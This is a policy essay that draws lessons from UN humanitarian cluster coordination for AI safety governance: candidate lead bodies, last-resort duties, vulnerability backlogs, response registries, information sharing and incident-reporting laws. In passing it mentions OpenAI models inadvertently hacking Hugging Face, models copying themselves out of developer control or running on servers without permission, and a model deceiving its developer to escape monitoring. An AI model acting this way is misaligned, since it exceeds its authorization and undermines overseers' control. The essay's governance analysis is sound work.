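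Steets and colleagues found that sharing leadership made clusters more credible to charities. It also kept clusters working in places UN staff could not enter for security reasons. In the DRC, Uganda and Somalia, charities led some clusters at lower administrative levels, which Stoddard and colleagues thought had greatly helped the flow of information. But shared leadership could also obstruct that flow when nobody had defined who did what.

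Charities had called for more of these positions, yet some turned them down. They feared that the UN partner would dominate, could not afford a coordinator, or found the duties too vague. Others wanted to stay free to criticize the lead agency. This last reason is hard to overcome, because a charity independent enough to balance the lead agency also has the most independence to lose by joining it. Some lead agencies were reluctant too, a complaint that Stoddard and colleagues heard most often about WHO in the DRC.

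A charity could instead lend an employee to the lead agency as coordinator. This showed promise for filling posts faster and including more organizations, but not every charity was willing to give up its best people.

### The World Food Programme and WHO as leads

In *Evaluation synthesis of WFP's engagement in humanitarian coordination*, the World Food Programme (WFP, 2026) drew on 65 independent evaluations carried out since 2018. During that period, it led the logistics and emergency telecommunications clusters, which have since merged, and co-led the food security cluster with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. It performed well in these formally assigned roles. Partners described it as flexible and generous, and its transport and communications services kept other organizations' operations running. In Syria, the food security cluster worked with its partners to avoid duplicating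 aid.

Where WFP's role was less clear, the results were mixed. It sometimes took charge because nobody else could, which helped meet urgent needs. But it did not always tell its partners in time that it had done so, and it sometimes consulted them too little. Unclear roles in cash assistance risked duplicated effort. In Ukraine, WFP sometimes worked in isolation on cash transfers, and it disagreed with other organizations about how much to pay people. In Zimbabwe, it relied too heavily on its own capacity and missed chances to work with others on farming and early warning.

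The clear roles were also the ones that suited WFP best, so clarity may not explain why it led well in them. Moving goods is its specialty, and members of a logistics cluster come to use a service, whereas many members of other clusters come hoping for a contract. A lead that provides a service to its members can therefore work well if they all have access to it and the lead does not use it to reward or punish them. WFP's own evaluation office wrote the synthesis and may have softened some judgments, although it reports plenty of criticism. In the summary for its governing board, WFP recommends clarifying its role outside the clusters it leads and treating coordination as a core duty of its staff, while keeping room for independent action in urgent cases.

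WHO's *Formative evaluation of the Global Health Cluster* (2025) examines an agency with several roles. WHO issues technical health guidance, runs emergency operations and leads the health cluster, which in March 2025 was active in 28 countries and had 2,072 partner organizations. WHO also co-chairs the group that sets the cluster's strategy, and provides its secretariat. An external team reviewed 179 documents, held 106 interviews and 19 group discussions, and studied six countries, three of them in person.

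The evaluators found WHO's roles clearly separated at the global level, but the roles often blurred within countries. This led to improvised lines of communication, isolated operations and limited cooperation with WHO's other emergency units. Headquarters staff had to do extra work to support the country clusters. The evaluators also saw a risk that WHO would put other priorities ahead of its lead role. They judged that the global cluster had made good use of very limited resources, which were $4.16 million for 2024 and 2025 and six core staff at WHO. But they could not determine how much the cluster had improved health, because WHO had no baselines or system for measuring final outcomes.

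The evaluators recommended that the global cluster approach donors directly and manage some of its own money. This would protect coordination when the lead agency wants to spend its budget on other things. It would also give the cluster a reason to compete with WHO for donors, and the summary does not explain how to prevent that.

### Who could lead in AI

A lead organization for AI safety would do similar work. It would bring developers together, plan joint tests, point out dangers nobody was testing for and explain the field's shared concerns to governments. Several existing bodies could take on this role. Since nobody has tested them in it, the ratings below are judgments based on what made humanitarian lead agencies effective.

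| Candidate | Competence | Neutrality | Resources | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | High, through its members | Low, since its members compete | Fees and experts from members | Good among members, uncertain elsewhere |
| National AI institute | High in testing, if developers give access | Fair between companies, weak between countries | Public budget | Voluntary, and strongest at home |
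| International network of institutes | Uneven across members | Better, but China was not a founder | Mostly borrowed from members | Good among member governments |
| EU AI Office | Growing | Independent of companies, but tied to EU law | Public budget and legal powers | Compulsory within the EU |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It supports safety research, develops common practices and manages an agreement to share information about threats. No other candidate is as close to the people who build the most capable models, so it has the kind of practical knowledge that Stoddard and colleagues considered essential.

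It is also the candidate most exposed to conflicts of interest. Its members compete for the same customers, and some fund and supply others. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI. A small developer that rents its computers from a member might hesitate to tell the forum about a safety problem that could drive away its own customers. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face the same conflicts because developers would run it too.

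National institutes do not sell AI models, so they do not compete with developers. The two best known have both changed their names and emphasis. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Both gain technical knowledge by testing models under voluntary agreements, but a developer that disliked their conclusions could reduce their access.

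They are also less neutral between countries than between companies. The Commerce Department gave the renamed US center the additional job of defending American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation that rated DeepSeek's models below American ones in performance and security. The findings may well be right, but a Chinese developer would be unlikely to accept the center as a neutral convener. Britain has a milder conflict of interest, because its government also wants investment from the companies whose models it tests.

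An international network could reduce this national bias. Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. Its members have run joint tests of models, and the new name fits that narrower, technical remit. But most of its staff and money belong to the member institutes, whose managers put their own work first for the same reason a UN agency's country managers might.

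The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine their providers in August 2026. Developers who want to sell in the EU therefore have to deal with the office as a regulator, and they may be less frank about a failed safeguard with an organization that can fine them for it. Even the office's voluntary work has met resistance. Meta refused to sign the code of practice that independent experts drafted under the office's direction in 2025, although most other large American developers did.

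A national institute working through the international network is probably the best choice to lead joint testing. It can judge technical work and does not sell a rival product, and the network gives other governments some say. It would still need a full-time coordinator with a protected budget, and it should not help decide which developers receive public contracts. The Frontier Model Forum may be the better convener for urgent technical problems that only developers understand, provided that someone from outside the industry co-chairs.

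An independent evaluator such as METR would be an obvious candidate for that seat. It would face the same choice as the charities that declined to lead clusters, because it relies on developers for access but must stay free to publish findings they dislike. It could reasonably accept only if the terms guaranteed that freedom in writing and someone other than the companies it evaluates funded the post.

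## Problems that no organization owns

Even a good lead agency finds needs that no member of its cluster can or will meet. The lead agency's last-resort duty, to make sure someone fills a critical gap, was meant for these cases. According to Stoddard and colleagues, some people saw this duty as the core of the reform and thought that without it, a cluster was only the old sector meeting under another name. When a problem falls between two clusters, neither lead agency clearly has this duty.

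### How the last-resort duty weakened

The duty originally meant that a lead agency would use its own money or supplies. If a camp had no latrines and no charity would build them, UNICEF, as the lead for water and sanitation, would have to build them.

By 2007, Stoddard and colleagues had found no case in which a lead agency had carried out this duty or a country team had called on one to do so. Most lead agencies thought it had no practical relevance to their work. There were many gaps, including huge ones in Somalia, but lead agencies responded by asking donors for more money and looking for more charities to do the work, with mixed success. Charities in Somalia complained that the UN was passing the duty on to them in a difficult environment without covering the cost of starting new operations.

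One reason was that nobody had set a threshold for how severe a need had to be, or how many people it had to affect, before the duty applied. There was also no procedure for invoking the duty, so an agency could leave a gap open without clearly breaking a rule. The other obstacle was money. A few coordinators said their agencies did not have the power to fill the larger gaps, which depended on donors and partners. The evaluators passed on a suggestion for a last-resort fund, either within each agency or linked to an existing common fund.

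The IASC issued guidance on the duty in 2008. According to Steets and colleagues, it told lead agencies to do their utmost to fill gaps and, if necessary, to appeal for more resources, since no single organization could realistically fill every gap in its sector. Most lead agencies took up the second part and became what the evaluators called "advocates of last resort", telling donors about gaps and asking them to pay for filling them. The current definition, on the Logistics Cluster's website, covers only crucial gaps that the cluster has identified and the response plan includes. It also makes the duty conditional on access, security and funding. The funding condition weakens the duty most, since many gaps exist because nobody has paid to fill them.

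In the 2010 evaluation's survey, 26% of respondents said they had seen a lead agency act as provider of last resort. That is an improvement on 2007, when the evaluators found no examples, but the figure doesn't measure the share of gaps that lead agencies filled. Several respondents may have had the same case in mind, and some may have counted an appeal to donors.

The agencies that did fill gaps themselves had reserves. UNICEF could draw on emergency budgets, borrow from its regular programs or open its emergency stocks, at least for some urgent needs. WFP had a special account that gave the food, logistics and telecommunications clusters access to start-up money in an emergency. Both are large agencies, so size may explain part of the difference, but an agency without spare money could not have filled gaps even if it wanted to.

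Readily available money caused a different problem in emergency telecommunications. WFP raised funds and supplied equipment by default, rather than only after others had failed to. This was fast and helped in some places, but it worsened tensions in the global cluster, where others saw it as duplicating their efforts.

Steets and colleagues wanted to keep the original duty. They recommended flexible budgets or stockpiles for every lead agency, and one or more "donors of last resort" for every cluster. They also pointed out that coordination cannot remove some causes of gaps. A lead agency with enough supplies still cannot deliver aid if a government or an armed group denies it access.

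### Problems between clusters

In Haiti, people used schools as shelters after the 2008 storms. When displaced families live in a school, the shelter cluster gains housing but the education cluster loses classrooms, and neither can settle the matter alone. The work of the education, health, and water and sanitation clusters also overlapped on toilets and water in schools. In Myanmar and Uganda, land issues went unaddressed. Shelter, farming and the return of displaced people can all depend on who owns a piece of land, but no cluster focused mainly on land.

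By custom, OCHA and the Humanitarian Coordinator were responsible for coordination across clusters, although OCHA's role was poorly defined. Steets and colleagues found that this coordination was weak in almost all the countries they studied. Clusters held joint meetings, but mostly to exchange information. Nobody systematically listed problems that cut across sectors or checked later whether anyone had dealt with them. Higher-level disputes went to the country team, whose members attended as heads of their agencies and often knew too little about the clusters to speak for them.

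The early recovery cluster took on some of the leftover problems. In Haiti it set up a popular task force on street cleaning, and in the occupied Palestinian territory it organized a strategy workshop for several clusters. These efforts usually achieved little, because the cluster had neither the staff nor the mandate. Leftover problems also have little in common, so each one needs different organizations. Temporary groups on a single subject, such as drought in the occupied Palestinian territory or water scarcity in Myanmar, suited these problems better.

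Gender and disability concern every cluster, which made it easy for each to leave them to the others. In Haiti, food distributions put women in acute danger despite WFP's preparations. Camps in Haiti and the DRC lacked separate toilets for women and men. It was unclear whether the lead agencies, the coordinators, OCHA or the global advisers on each subject were responsible. Needs surveys also rarely broke down results by sex and age, so clusters tended to notice such problems only after they occurred.

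Advisers who had time to work with several clusters made a clear difference. In Gaza, the coordinator of a group on disability advised the other clusters, which then paid much more attention to the subject. A gender adviser in the DRC persuaded three national clusters to adopt minimum commitments for women, men, girls and boys. In other cases, agencies wasted this expertise by putting a gender expert in Uganda and a protection expert in the occupied Palestinian territory to work as coordinators, which left them little time to advise.

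The DRC was also the one country in the evaluation where coordination across clusters worked reasonably well. Each cluster there wrote recommendations, and the clusters' joint meetings and the local version of the IASC followed up on them. If a recommendation needed several clusters, these bodies could set up a temporary group. In North Kivu, written terms of reference stated the purpose, membership and meeting times of each level of coordination.

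The procedure probably wasn't the only thing that helped. The DRC had a strong Humanitarian Coordinator who used the clusters' advice, and its OCHA office assessed the clusters twice a year. Tracking also didn't provide money or authority. The country's common fund still had difficulty paying for projects that spanned several sectors, and the dispute over who should receive aid remained unresolved during the evaluation.

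### Software flaws that AI finds faster than people fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its strongest models so they can find and fix flaws in important software. Much of this software is open source, meaning anyone can read and copy the code. Its maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which changes go into the official version.

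The models have found flaws much faster than people have fixed them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November, Glasswing had produced 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349, or 5,276 without duplicates and withdrawn entries. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and 193 had yet to be reported. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Glasswing added 11,813 findings in the eight weeks before that date, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15.

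These figures make the repair work look slower than it is. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard showed 629 patched flaws on the same day. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the higher number includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. He adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may account for its harsh tone. An earlier version of the dashboard, quoted in May by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, shows the trend.

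| Anthropic's dashboard | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in less than six months, but the number without one tripled.

Most of the delay comes from work that people still do by hand. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000. Anthropic now offers to send its models' reports, without human review, to projects that ask for them. This is faster, but it leaves the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a tool for transferring data, received 45 reports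 from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, Poireault writes, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service's information page, acknowledges that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle and recommends the service only to those that are keeping up.

Anthropic's role here resembles that of an advocate of last resort. It finds a gap and tells the people who could fill it, but neither Anthropic nor those people have a duty to make sure it gets filled. The companies that build products on open-source code would all benefit from a patch, but each can wait for another to pay for it. Meanwhile, the danger grows because attackers can also use AI to look for the same flaws.

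### Harms without an operator and harms across categories

If someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to run a fraud from rented servers under a false name, the victims cannot identify the operator and the developer cannot recall the model. The company that owns the servers can close the account, a website can stop offering the altered copy, and banks can block some of the payments. Each measure solves part of the problem, but the operator can open another account the next day. Someone would have to bring these companies together and check whether the fraud had stopped, but no organization currently has that task.

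Companies' policies leave a similar gap between types of danger. Frontier safety policies sort risks into categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with separate tests and safeguards for each. Mengesha gives examples that do not fit these categories. An attack on computer systems could disable the safety controls of a biological laboratory. A model could copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation was. Psychological harm could build up slowly among vulnerable users. A developer might have good specialists in each category and still have no plan for the attack on the laboratory, just as the clusters had experts on schools and shelter but no agreed way to handle a school used as a shelter.

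Mengesha argues more broadly that these policies cover prevention but neglect what several organizations would do together if prevention failed. He credits the companies with clear internal triggers and firm commitments to withhold models that lack the required safeguards. But even prevention that works 99% of the time will probably let some failures through, and in a crisis the companies, cloud providers and governments involved might be discussing their plans with one another for the first time. Mengesha still considers prevention essential, but he argues that additional effort would now achieve more in joint response.

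That claim is plausible but unproven, since he does not estimate what either kind of effort costs or achieves. His explanation for the neglect is more convincing. A company that keeps staff and computers ready for an emergency bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. Managers at UN agencies resented lending staff to clusters for the same reason. Companies also gain from staying vague, because a published plan limits their managers' choices and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators.

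### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, a collection of plans that organizations file before a crisis. It would work in four steps:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members chooses a set of scenarios and specifies the harm in each. A public authority maintains the registry.
2. Frontier developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file "if-then" plans. Each plan states what would trigger action, what the organization would do and what resources it has set aside.
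3. The registry compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements. The filings carry dates and follow a standard form, which makes it harder for an organization to change its story later.
4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios are missing or unrealistic, and the panel revises the set.

The comparison in the third step is the most valuable part. For example, a model might be running on a cloud provider's servers without permission. The developer is counting on the provider to shut the servers down within two hours of a call, but the provider's plan requires a court order, which takes three days. Each plan looks sensible alone, and only someone who reads them together will notice the problem. All the scenarios could be shared widely, but only the organizations involved and the authority would see the plans, because the plans would reveal weaknesses.

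Mengesha proposes incentives for companies to file good plans. Better plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company could also post a bond, a sum of money that it would lose if its own trigger occurred and it failed to act. Regular scores for each company's preparedness could determine how closely auditors examined it and how much capital it had to hold.

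These incentives could also backfire. If companies lose a bond when they break a promise, they have a reason to promise little, so empty plans would have to score poorly. Someone would also have to rule on whether a trigger had occurred, and a company about to lose its bond would dispute the ruling. Rewarding companies with lighter regulation is risky if a well-written document is enough to earn it.

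Mengesha acknowledges some of the dangers. Organizations might file plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out, or mistake a filed plan for real preparation. The scenarios might be too narrow to include new risks or too broad to prepare for. Companies might press the panel to leave out inconvenient scenarios, and officials might add some to expand their powers. Rival governments are unlikely to share their plans, so Mengesha suggests starting within one country, between two allies or in one sector. A first version would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

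Even a well-run registry would not fill the gaps it found. If no plan covers the cost of helping hospitals recover from an attack, the registry can report this and suggest that someone add the cost to their plan. Clusters could also report gaps in aid and suggest who might fill them, but many gaps stayed open. The registry could adopt the DRC's practice of following up every recommendation until someone had dealt with it or openly refused. But if everyone refused, one organization would still have to act.

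### What a last-resort duty for AI would need

A last-resort duty for AI would need a named holder, because each developer can leave a shared duty to the others. Different gaps could have different holders. A national cybersecurity agency or a well-funded foundation could take on unpatched flaws in important open-source software. An open-weight model that criminals are using requires a public body that can work with police and server owners. The United States already names government agencies to bring together the owners and operators in each sector of critical infrastructure, such as energy. Those agencies would be natural holders of the duty for harms in their sectors.

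The holder would also need money before the emergency, though perhaps less than the size of the backlog suggests. If an engineer needed an average of three days to check a report and write and test a patch, the 4,458 flaws without a known patch would take one person about 61 years. At $250,000 a year, that would be roughly $15 million. Both assumptions are invented, and the tens of thousands of findings that nobody has reviewed could multiply the total. Still, a group of large technology companies could afford it, which suggests that the backlog persists more because no one has to pay for the work than because the work is too expensive.

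Developers and the largest users of the software could pay into a reserve in advance. A small group that includes maintainers should decide how to spend it, rather than the holder alone, because clusters often had problems when lead agencies took part in funding decisions. Companies might neglect repairs if they expect the reserve to cover them, so the holder should be able to recover its costs from a company that ignored a flaw in its own product.

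Legal access differs from one problem to the next. Anyone may write a patch for open-source code, but users of the official version receive it only if the maintainers accept it. The holder might do more good by paying maintainers to review patches than by writing more patches. With closed-source software, even looking for flaws can require permission, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* limits the company's own searches to cases where it has authorization. Shutting down a server takes the owner's consent or a legal order, which may not be enforceable abroad. A government could pass laws or sign agreements to widen this access, but a holder without access could only advocate, like a lead agency that cannot enter a war zone.

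Finally, the duty needs a trigger that does not depend on the holder's willingness to act. For software, the duty could begin when a verified critical flaw in a program that hospitals or banks rely on is still unpatched 60 days after the maintainers received the report. A harm that crosses several categories is harder to define in advance, so any affected government or company could ask a named official to invoke the duty, and the official would have to answer publicly within a fixed time, such as 48 hours.

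## Information sharing and its limits

An organization cannot avoid duplicating work or fill a gap unless it knows what the others are doing. Most of the aid workers Steets and colleagues consulted strongly appreciated the chance to exchange information in clusters. Yet in all six countries, the evaluators found serious problems with how clusters collected, passed on and stored information. AI developers have more recently begun to warn one another about attacks and dangerous capabilities, and some governments now require them to report incidents.

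### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, separates the three activities in its title, which people often treat as one.

| | Voluntary sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Continuous, often before any harm | After an incident, by a deadline | In real time, once someone identifies an incident |
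| **Direction** | Among developers, researchers and governments | Usually from a company to an authority | Among whoever can help contain it |
| **Purpose** | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the harm and recovering |

Suppose a developer finds that a series of prompts makes its model explain how to sabotage a water plant. It can warn its rivals, whose models may have the same flaw. If someone then uses the prompts to damage a plant, the developer may have to report this to a public authority. But a report due in two weeks will not help the developer and the plant's operator block the attacker and restore the water supply during the attack.

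In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A stricter duty to report the incident afterwards would not have made the response faster. The forum's brief makes the general point that a reporting rule does not create the staff or procedures to act on a report.

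The brief would make reporting near misses and minor anomalies voluntary, because requiring reports of all of them could bury the serious cases. This makes sense for the authority that has to read the reports, but companies have the least reason to volunteer their most embarrassing near misses.

### The "Who does What Where" table

OCHA's main tool for showing who is active in an emergency is a table called "Who does What Where", or 3W. Each entry gives an organization, its activity and the place. Anyone who looks up a district can see, for example, that two charities plan to drill wells there and none plans to treat malnourished children.

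Steets and colleagues found that the table gave a very useful overview and exposed major gaps and duplication. In many cases, organizations learned from it or from cluster meetings that they were planning similar projects in the same area. But it seldom had enough detail to guide local planning, and it generally omitted whether a project had funding or had started. A district where three charities had proposed projects but none had funding could therefore look well served. Many aid workers wanted OCHA to add "when" and "how" to the table.

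More detail can also make a system unusable. The Gaza Response Activity Database, a more ambitious attempt to record aid projects, was very costly to set up and almost impossible to maintain, and local organizations struggled to access it.

Tools with a narrower purpose worked better. Shelter databases in Haiti and the occupied Palestinian territory, and an education database in Uganda, systematically revealed duplication. They also exposed people who had claimed the same support several times and teachers who did not come to work. In the DRC, the food security cluster compiled tables of planned projects so members could notice overlaps before hiring staff or buying supplies.

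Even good records can be hard to combine. In Uganda, UNHCR and OCHA recorded similar information in incompatible systems, which wasted effort and sometimes lost data. IASC guidance made lead agencies responsible for information within their clusters and OCHA responsible for information between them, but these responsibilities overlapped in practice. The types of data and the way agencies collected them also changed over time, which caused similar problems.

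Much of the information never reached a database. Clusters exchanged it mainly in meetings, so absent members missed it, and coordinators took much of it with them when they left. OCHA ran cluster websites in most countries, which helped preserve records, but the sites were seldom easy to use and often no one had time to update them. A confidential exchange among AI developers could lose information in the same way if only a few employees know what the other companies have told them.

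### Why agencies kept their own surveys

Agencies assess what people need before planning aid. Clusters helped them share the results but did little to stop them from repeating the assessments. People in Myanmar and Uganda told the evaluators that different organizations had asked them the same or very similar questions. Attempts to fix the problem had also multiplied. Steets and colleagues listed eight global initiatives on needs assessment then under way, and one survey respondent complained of such projects "lurking beneath every desk in Geneva".

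Agencies had good reasons to keep their own surveys. The results helped them raise money, and doing the surveys gave them access to an area and its people. The first charity to survey a district meets the local leaders and can show donors why it should be the one to work there. Many organizations also had firm internal rules on how to assess needs. A better common questionnaire would not change any of this. An agency that gives up its survey risks losing income and territory, while much of the benefit goes to villagers, who answer fewer questions.

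Joint assessments became more common in the DRC, Chad and Myanmar. In Myanmar, clusters designed the indicators and questionnaires for one joint assessment and checked the analysis. The DRC's nutrition cluster set up a group to make sure survey results were credible. But some joint assessments involved large teams that arrived with heavy military escorts and could intimidate the people they came to interview.

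Somalia had a more thorough solution, in which almost all aid organizations and donors relied on one body, the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit. The unit used field data, comparisons over several years and peer review. It probably mattered that donors accepted its work, because an agency has less need for its own survey if donors trust a shared one.

AI developers have similar reasons to keep their own safety tests. A company can use its results in marketing and in dealings with regulators, and the first company to design a test for a hazard may become the authority on it. Large customers and governments could weaken these incentives by accepting results from a shared test, as donors in Somalia did with the shared analysis.

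Repeatedly testing AI models is less wasteful than repeatedly surveying the same village. Each new model needs testing, and a second team may find what the first one missed. OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025 for this reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Most of the waste comes from several companies each paying to build nearly the same test.

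### An activity table for five developers

Five hypothetical developers could each list the hazards they have a test for, in a table like OCHA's but with hazards instead of districts.

| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Self-copying | Mass fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| **B** | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| **C** | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| **D** | Yes | – | Yes | – |
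| **E** | Yes | Yes | – | – |

All five developers list a test for biological weapons, and four list one for cyberattacks. None tests whether a model can run frauds on thousands of people at once. Two test whether a model can copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. A coordinator who saw only this table would ask someone to work on fraud and consider self-copying covered.

Now suppose the developers add how each test works and how far it has got.

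| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Self-copying | Mass fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Expert tasks, in use | Simulated network, in use | – | – |
| **B** | Expert tasks, in use | Simulated network, being built | – | – |
| **C** | Quiz, in use | Quiz, in use | Simulated server, unfunded | – |
| **D** | Expert tasks, planned | – | Simulated server, planned | – |
| **E** | Quiz, in use | Simulated network, planned | – | – |

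Only six of the eleven tests are in use, and neither self-copying test exists yet. C and D may each have put off the work because the other had listed it. The biology tests also overlap less than they seemed to, since a quiz measures what a model knows, while the expert tasks measure whether it can help someone carry out a plan.

The second table also shows where the developers could save money. D plans to build a biology test like the one A already uses, and E plans to build a simulated network like A's. If each test costs $2 million to build and A lets the others use its tests, D and E together save $4 million, enough to build one test of self-copying and one of mass fraud. Sharing the table doesn't oblige them to spend the savings this way, so someone also needs to be responsible for filling the gaps.

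The extra columns create risks. An attacker who saw the second table would learn that C has tested its model's hacking skills only with a quiz. The developers could therefore keep the full table among themselves and publish only the number of tests in use for each hazard. A developer might also list a planned test just to claim a subject before its rivals, much as agencies used surveys to enter an area. To discourage this, the developers could remove planned tests from the table after six months unless the developer responsible showed progress.

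### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data.
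- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or tamper with it. Members can share who might be responsible and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out advanced cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Members may use shared information only for specified safety and security purposes, such as designing evaluations, improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. They may use it in model development only to make models safer, for example by creating training data that corrects a known weakness. Without these limits, a company that described a dangerous capability might teach its rivals how to build it.

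The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, reports that members had successfully shared material ranging from collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols. The forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. In its May brief, the forum said the shared information had led to concrete improvements in members' safety and security.

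Outsiders cannot check these claims. The forum has not published how many warnings members have shared, an example of a flaw that a member fixed because of one, or how long members take to warn others after a discovery. One member could receive every warning and contribute none without the public finding out. The forum has to keep the jailbreaks secret, but it could publish the number of warnings in each category and the typical delay. An independent reviewer could also check confidentially whether recipients had acted on the warnings.

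Developers outside the forum, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, do not take part. The forum intends to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and is exploring what it could share with governments.

The members' best-known exchange concerns both a commercial threat and a safety problem. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the forum to detect "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's answers in violation of that model's terms of service. Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

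Sharing is especially useful here because each company sees only the requests that reach its own service. Someone who spreads the copying across three services might look like an ordinary customer to each. The companies also have an interest in stopping competitors from copying their work. Their cooperation therefore shows that rivals can share information about an outside threat to all of them, but it is much weaker evidence that a company will tell its rivals when its own safeguards have failed.

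### Antitrust, liability and secrecy

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition. A warning about a jailbreak is unlikely to break this rule, but safety discussions can easily lead to riskier subjects. If five developers tell one another that a capability is dangerous and then all delay the same kind of product, a regulator may have to decide whether they acted out of caution or formed a cartel. Joint action against copying is also sensitive because it targets other competitors. Sharing technical information with a foreign company can raise export control problems.

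The forum dealt with the antitrust risk by having its members' experts and lawyers define in advance what members could share. Meserole asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law, and considered such guidance especially valuable for distillation. Cybersecurity has a precedent in a 2015 US law that protected companies from antitrust claims and many lawsuits when they exchanged technical signs of an attack. It is uncertain how far such a law would cover a warning about a model's dangerous capabilities.

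Liability is harder to deal with. A warning to other companies is also written proof that the sender knew about a flaw on a certain date. If someone later suffers harm, a court may ask why the company kept selling the model. The forum warns in its brief that sharing loses value quickly when participants fear penalties or lawsuits, and it recommends that participation not inadvertently trigger a duty to report.

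That recommendation suits the forum's members, who would have to file the reports. Taken too far, it would let a company avoid a reporting duty by telling its rivals about an incident first. A fairer rule would prevent courts from using the warning as evidence but still require the company to report a qualifying incident and answer for the harm. US aviation has a similar arrangement, in which pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations, but not for accidents or crimes.

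Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and they may hesitate to brief a government agency if a journalist or competitor can later request the documents. Meserole asked for clarity about when an agency might have to disclose information a company had volunteered. He also advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. This advice also favors his own organization, which runs one of the existing channels. He further advised them to concentrate on information that someone can act on, which the Gaza database supports.

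### What developers have to report by law

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident can involve a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives deadlines for the initial report.

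California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies. Developers must also report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. The security company ObjectSecurity says they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

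| Rule | Kind of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious security breach, such as theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
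| California | Other critical safety incident | 15 days |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be of an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The main case that requires no injury is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could therefore fall outside the duty to report if nobody was hurt.

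California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for a report.

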